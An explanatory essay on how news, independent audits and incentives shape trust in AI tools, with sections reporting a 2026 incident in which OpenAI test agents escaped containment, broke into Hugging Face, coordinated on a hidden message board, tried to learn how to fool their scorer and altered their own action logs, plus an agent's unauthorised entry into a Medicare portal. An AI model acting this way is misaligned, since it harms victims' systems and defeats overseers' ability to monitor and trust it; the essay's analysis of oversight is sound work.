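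Safety is worthwhile for a developer only if an unsafe developer would lose at least 12.5 percentage points more of its users than a careful rival. If the unsafe developer loses 30% and the rival loses 10%, the 20-point gap is large enough. If the rival loses 25% instead, the gap shrinks to 5 points and safety is no longer worthwhile, even though more users have abandoned AI and the news seems to have had a bigger effect.

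A general loss of trust could still push companies towards safety. If each company suffers for its rivals' failures, all of them have a reason to demand common standards, or to expose a careless competitor before a newspaper does. But each can save money by leaving this work to the others, just as users can leave checking to other users.

Distrust can also harm users when it spreads too far. In three of the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply to a public service that used an algorithm than people who had read about a person's failure. The gap was largest, at about one point on a seven-point scale, among parents and pregnant women asked about financial help for families. A parent who doesn't apply because another state's software failed gives up money that her own state might have calculated correctly. Participants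 said what they would do if they needed the help, and none gave up a real payment.

### Whether news makes people check

Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues measured whether people checked AI outputs. They asked people for predictions, moral judgements and intentions, but someone can expect an algorithm to fail without checking its next output more closely. Applicants for disability benefits may be unable to check, since they seldom see how the state arrived at its figure.

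Counting how many people delete an app after a scandal would measure a real effect but lump together very different reactions. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 50 delete the app and 200 start opening the sources behind its answers. The count would show a 5% loss but miss the larger change, which is the 200 users who began checking. It also would not show where the 50 went. If they moved to a worse product that no reporter had examined, the news made them less safe.

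A better study would show users of two products either a true news story about one of the products or an unrelated story. It would then plant errors in both products' answers and record how many errors each person catches and how many correct answers they reject. Repeating the measurement a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

The difference between checking and quitting matters most when the news is about another company's product. The bookkeeper might read that a rival invoice tool became ten times as error-prone after its latest update, and then think there is a 20% chance that her own tool's error rate has risen from 0.2% to 2%. She should then expect an error rate of 0.56%, above the 0.44% at which a $20 check pays for itself, so she starts checking again. If her tool is as good as before, she will probably find nothing wrong, and she can reasonably stop after about 29 correct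 payments in a row. Her mistaken suspicion will have cost the firm about $580. If she cancels the subscription instead, she gets no new evidence about the tool, and her distrust can last as long as she remembers the story.

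## Independent audits and evaluations

An independent audit is an examination of a system or company by a body that the company does not control. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could settle the bookkeeper's suspicion about an update much faster than she can, by running the old and new versions of the invoice tool on the same few thousand invoices and counting the mistakes each makes. The audit helps her only if she can find out what the auditor examined and when.

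### What an auditor can see

Users see only their own results, and reporters depend on public products, leaks and people willing to talk. If the developer grants access, an auditor can pool results from all customers, check whether the developer ran its safety tests, and question the engineers who approved the last update.

Some researchers audit AI products without the company's invitation, as Buolamwini and Raji did when they tested commercial face-analysis products. But companies can make such work risky for researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of service of prominent AI companies, though meant to deter misuse, also discouraged good-faith safety evaluations. The "safe harbor" is a commitment by companies not to punish such research. Invited auditors don't face this risk, but the company usually decides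 what they may see.

### How to read an audit

A reader needs a few facts about an audit before she can use its findings.

| What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A result for one version may not hold for the next |
| Date of the tests | The auditor may have finished months before publication |
| Scope | A test of accuracy can't show whether the developer deleted confidential price lists |
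| Access | If the company picked the records, the auditor may have missed the worst ones |
| Who paid | An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient |
| Who could edit the report | A company with a veto can remove the most damaging finding |
| What the company held back | Readers can't allow for a gap they don't know about |

If the bookkeeper reads on the invoice tool's website that "independent experts" found it 99.8% accurate, she can do very little with the figure, because she doesn't know whether the experts tested the version she uses or whether they tested it on invoices like hers.

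The number of test cases also matters. With the figures used earlier, a $20 check is worthwhile when more than about 0.44% of payments are wrong. An auditor who tests 3,000 typical invoices and finds no more than seven errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.44%. If she tests only 300 and finds none, the rate could still be as high as 1%, so the bookkeeper should keep checking.

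### Why audits age

An audit report describes the version of a tool that the auditor tested, and the published report stays the same when the developer updates the tool. Suppose the developer updates it every month, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that the auditor had ruled out. The chance that at least one update has introduced such a fault is 26% after six months and 46% after a year.

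Auditors can slow this decline by rerunning the same tests. If they rerun them every three months and the developer fixes whatever they find, the chance of an undetected fault never rises above about 14%. But they have to keep some test cases secret, or the developer could tune the tool to pass them.

Findings about a company's procedures may last longer than findings about a model. If an auditor confirms that a developer's staff follow a rule against releasing any update before it passes a safety test, an update doesn't make that finding obsolete. But a new manager could make it obsolete, and a company with good procedures can still release a bad version.

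### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned in stages what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an AI agent system but doesn't know whose model was behind it |
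| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents also got into four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed account based on its own records |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the agents had communicated on a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish theirs |

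Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had detected the break-in itself, largely with its own AI tools. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

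OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It gave no date, so readers could not tell that the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's August report supplied the date and conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, which shows that a company's own report can contain facts that embarrass it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

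### What the outsiders added

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed the message board, but the investigators worked out its scale. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

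The investigators also revised the company's account of the motive. In July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to obtain the answers to the hacking test. METR found that the models could already produce the answers. The models expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check.

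A system that tries to deceive its graders is a wider problem than one that copies answers, because it could also make later checks less reliable for anyone who depends on them. METR found that some agents had altered the records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the alterations were small. The game-theory models assumed that anyone who checks learns the truth, but these agents were trying to mislead whoever checked them.

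Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. METR's report partly fills this gap by confirming that the instructions restricted agents to one intended way of solving each task, so the agents weren't simply following orders when they looked for other ways. METR adds that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took requests from one another, but METR did not investigate this.

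On 26 August, OpenAI added a link to the newer findings at the top of its July statement and left the original explanation of the motive below it. Someone who reads only the older text will get an account that the outside investigators have since corrected.

### What the investigators could not examine

After the attack, METR listed what independent researchers would need to find the root causes of such an incident. The Decoder summarised the list, which can be compared with what OpenAI provided.

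| Access on METR's list | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | One of the two known models, but not the internal one behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

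OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. METR's report therefore gives customers little help in judging whether it could happen again, a question the investigators had agreed not to examine.

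OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they know who could remove material and roughly what is missing.

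OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators said this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied another 1,196 transcripts that partly overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Other auditors could use the same method to test whether a company has handed over the relevant records.

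The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR says it can't rule out that the reading agents lied. Using another company's model for part of the work would have offered some protection, but OpenAI might have objected to sharing its transcripts with a competitor.

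Companies often cite trade secrets to justify limits on access. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, replies that outside reviewers already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Her comparison is a good argument for letting auditors see more, but a weaker one for letting them publish more, because a reviewer can judge a design while keeping it confidential. The bookkeeper would then have the reviewer's verdict without the evidence for it, and would have to decide how much to trust the reviewer.

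### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, but when a victim doesn't, outsiders may depend entirely on the company whose AI was involved to disclose it. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

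Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The agent's access went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then did not notify the agency for at least another 29. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

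The government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it from a government announcement later in September.

The investigation by METR and Redwood couldn't have revealed the Medicare incident, because its scope excluded other targets. OpenAI had recorded the incident three days before the investigators' last visit began. The investigators had stated the scope clearly, but a reader who took their report as a general examination of OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled.

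US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was above it.

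The researchers chose a group of plants at random, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

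The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors and how much from repeating their measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI system, which two honest auditors might test quite differently. The experiment does show that auditors can distort even a simple measurement when their client pays them.

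METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the investigation. But METR says its work still depends on good relationships with AI companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it says this affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI can also choose a friendlier auditor next time, which the Gujarat plants under the new system could not do.

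Paying auditors to find faults can backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to study private regulators that check AI companies on a government's behalf. Bova and colleagues warn against "bounty" incentives, which reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, because companies may learn which regulators look carefully and adjust their conduct.

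Suppose an auditor loses 1 point by auditing carefully and gains 5 for each unsafe company she catches, and companies cut corners only when their auditor is careless. A careful auditor catches nobody and loses 1 point, so she does better if she stops auditing carefully. The regulators in the model by Alalawi and colleagues have the same incentive.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" incentives instead. The government pays the auditor unless it discovers that she missed unsafe behaviour she should have caught. With the same invented numbers, a careful auditor keeps 4, while a careless one keeps 5 if nobody discovers what she missed and nothing if somebody does. Careful work therefore pays better only if misses are discovered more than one time in five. In Gujarat, repeated measurements revealed them. For an AI company, a second auditor, a reporter or a victim like Hugging Face might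 reveal them.

### Rules and promises

Fortune reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. If such a rule had applied in Australia, with the 15 days counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident two weeks before it did. But the public may not learn whether a company met the deadline. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report.

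On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator would evaluate AI models itself and could impose significant penalties. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, so none of this is binding yet. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

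A duty to report incidents cannot replace an audit, because the company writes the reports itself and can include only what it has noticed. Evaluations by the regulator would matter more to users, particularly if the regulator published them and the companies had no say in who carried them out.

In the United States, the commitments made in September 2026 are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor but has no legal force. The companies can drop these arrangements when they become inconvenient, which is when users would need them most. An evaluator working inside a company may see far more than METR did in six days, but users will benefit directly only if she can publish her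 findings without the company's permission.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. A register would help the bookkeeper find out who is responsible for an audit, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that it would improve honesty less than changing who picks and pays the auditor.

### Whether a seal of approval makes users careless

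A common objection to audits is that people who see a seal of approval will stop checking for themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. People in a flight simulator study missed more failures when the automation performed steadily, and participants in Longoni's study believed a reassuring statement about algorithms without any evidence for it.

Suppose the invoice tool gets 2% of payments wrong, and the bookkeeper checks every payment, at $20 per check, and catches 90% of the errors. Each missed error costs the firm $5,000, so checks and missed errors together cost an average of $30 per invoice. An audit then leads the developer to cut the error rate to 0.5%, and the bookkeeper sees the seal and stops checking. More errors now get through, 0.5% of payments instead of 0.2%, but the firm's average cost falls to $25. Counting only missed errors would make the audit look harmful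 even though it saved the firm money.

If the seal is worthless and the error rate is still 2%, the cost rises to $100 per invoice. With these figures, a user who stops checking because of a seal saves money on average only if such seals are accurate more than about 93% of the time. That is a high standard for an auditor whom the developer chose and paid. The objection doesn't apply to users who never checked, because they had no checks to give up.

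Defenders of audits can reply that one shared audit is far cheaper than having every customer check separately. At $20 an invoice, testing 3,000 invoices costs $60,000. If 500 customers each did this, they would spend $30 million in total, whereas sharing one audit would cost them $120 each. Even if the auditor repeated the tests after every monthly update, each customer would pay only $1,440 a year. A shared audit also removes the temptation to free-ride on other customers' checks, provided someone has arranged to pay the auditor.

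The reply is strongest for faults that users can't find however closely they check, and weaker for faults that depend on how a particular firm uses the tool. An auditor working with typical invoices may never see the handwritten credit notes that one small supplier still sends, but the bookkeeper can compare those with the delivery notes in a minute or two. If the audit report lists the kinds of document that the auditor didn't test, the bookkeeper knows which ones to check.
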